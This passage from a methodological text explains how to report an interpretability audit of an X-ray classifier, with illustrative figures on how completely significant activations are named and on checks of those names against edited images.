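| Complete coverage | 90 X-rays (45%) have a name for every significant activation |
| Named share of the positive evidence | median 82%, but below 20% in one X-ray out of ten |
| Checks on the names | the "tag" feature switched off in 46 of 50 X-rays after an editor removed the tag |

Both coverage figures are necessary. In this example, partial coverage of 92% is compatible with a forbidden cue in 58% of the X-rays. Complete coverage limits the share of X-rays that could contain a hidden cue. The report should also state the rule for choosing significant activations, since a looser rule can raise complete coverage without anyone naming another feature.

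Analysts need to report the spread of the named share of the evidence as well as its average, because the median can be high even when a few X-rays have almost no named evidence. If they have also named the evidence for rival classes, they can report how often the named evidence alone gives the classifier's answer.

The entry on checks should record who chose the names, what list they chose from, how many names were tested, and how many failed. "An expert reviewed the names" isn't enough, because the expert may have looked only at the images that suggested the names. Testing the names on new or edited X-rays gives the auditor an error rate, which can be used to calculate the range.
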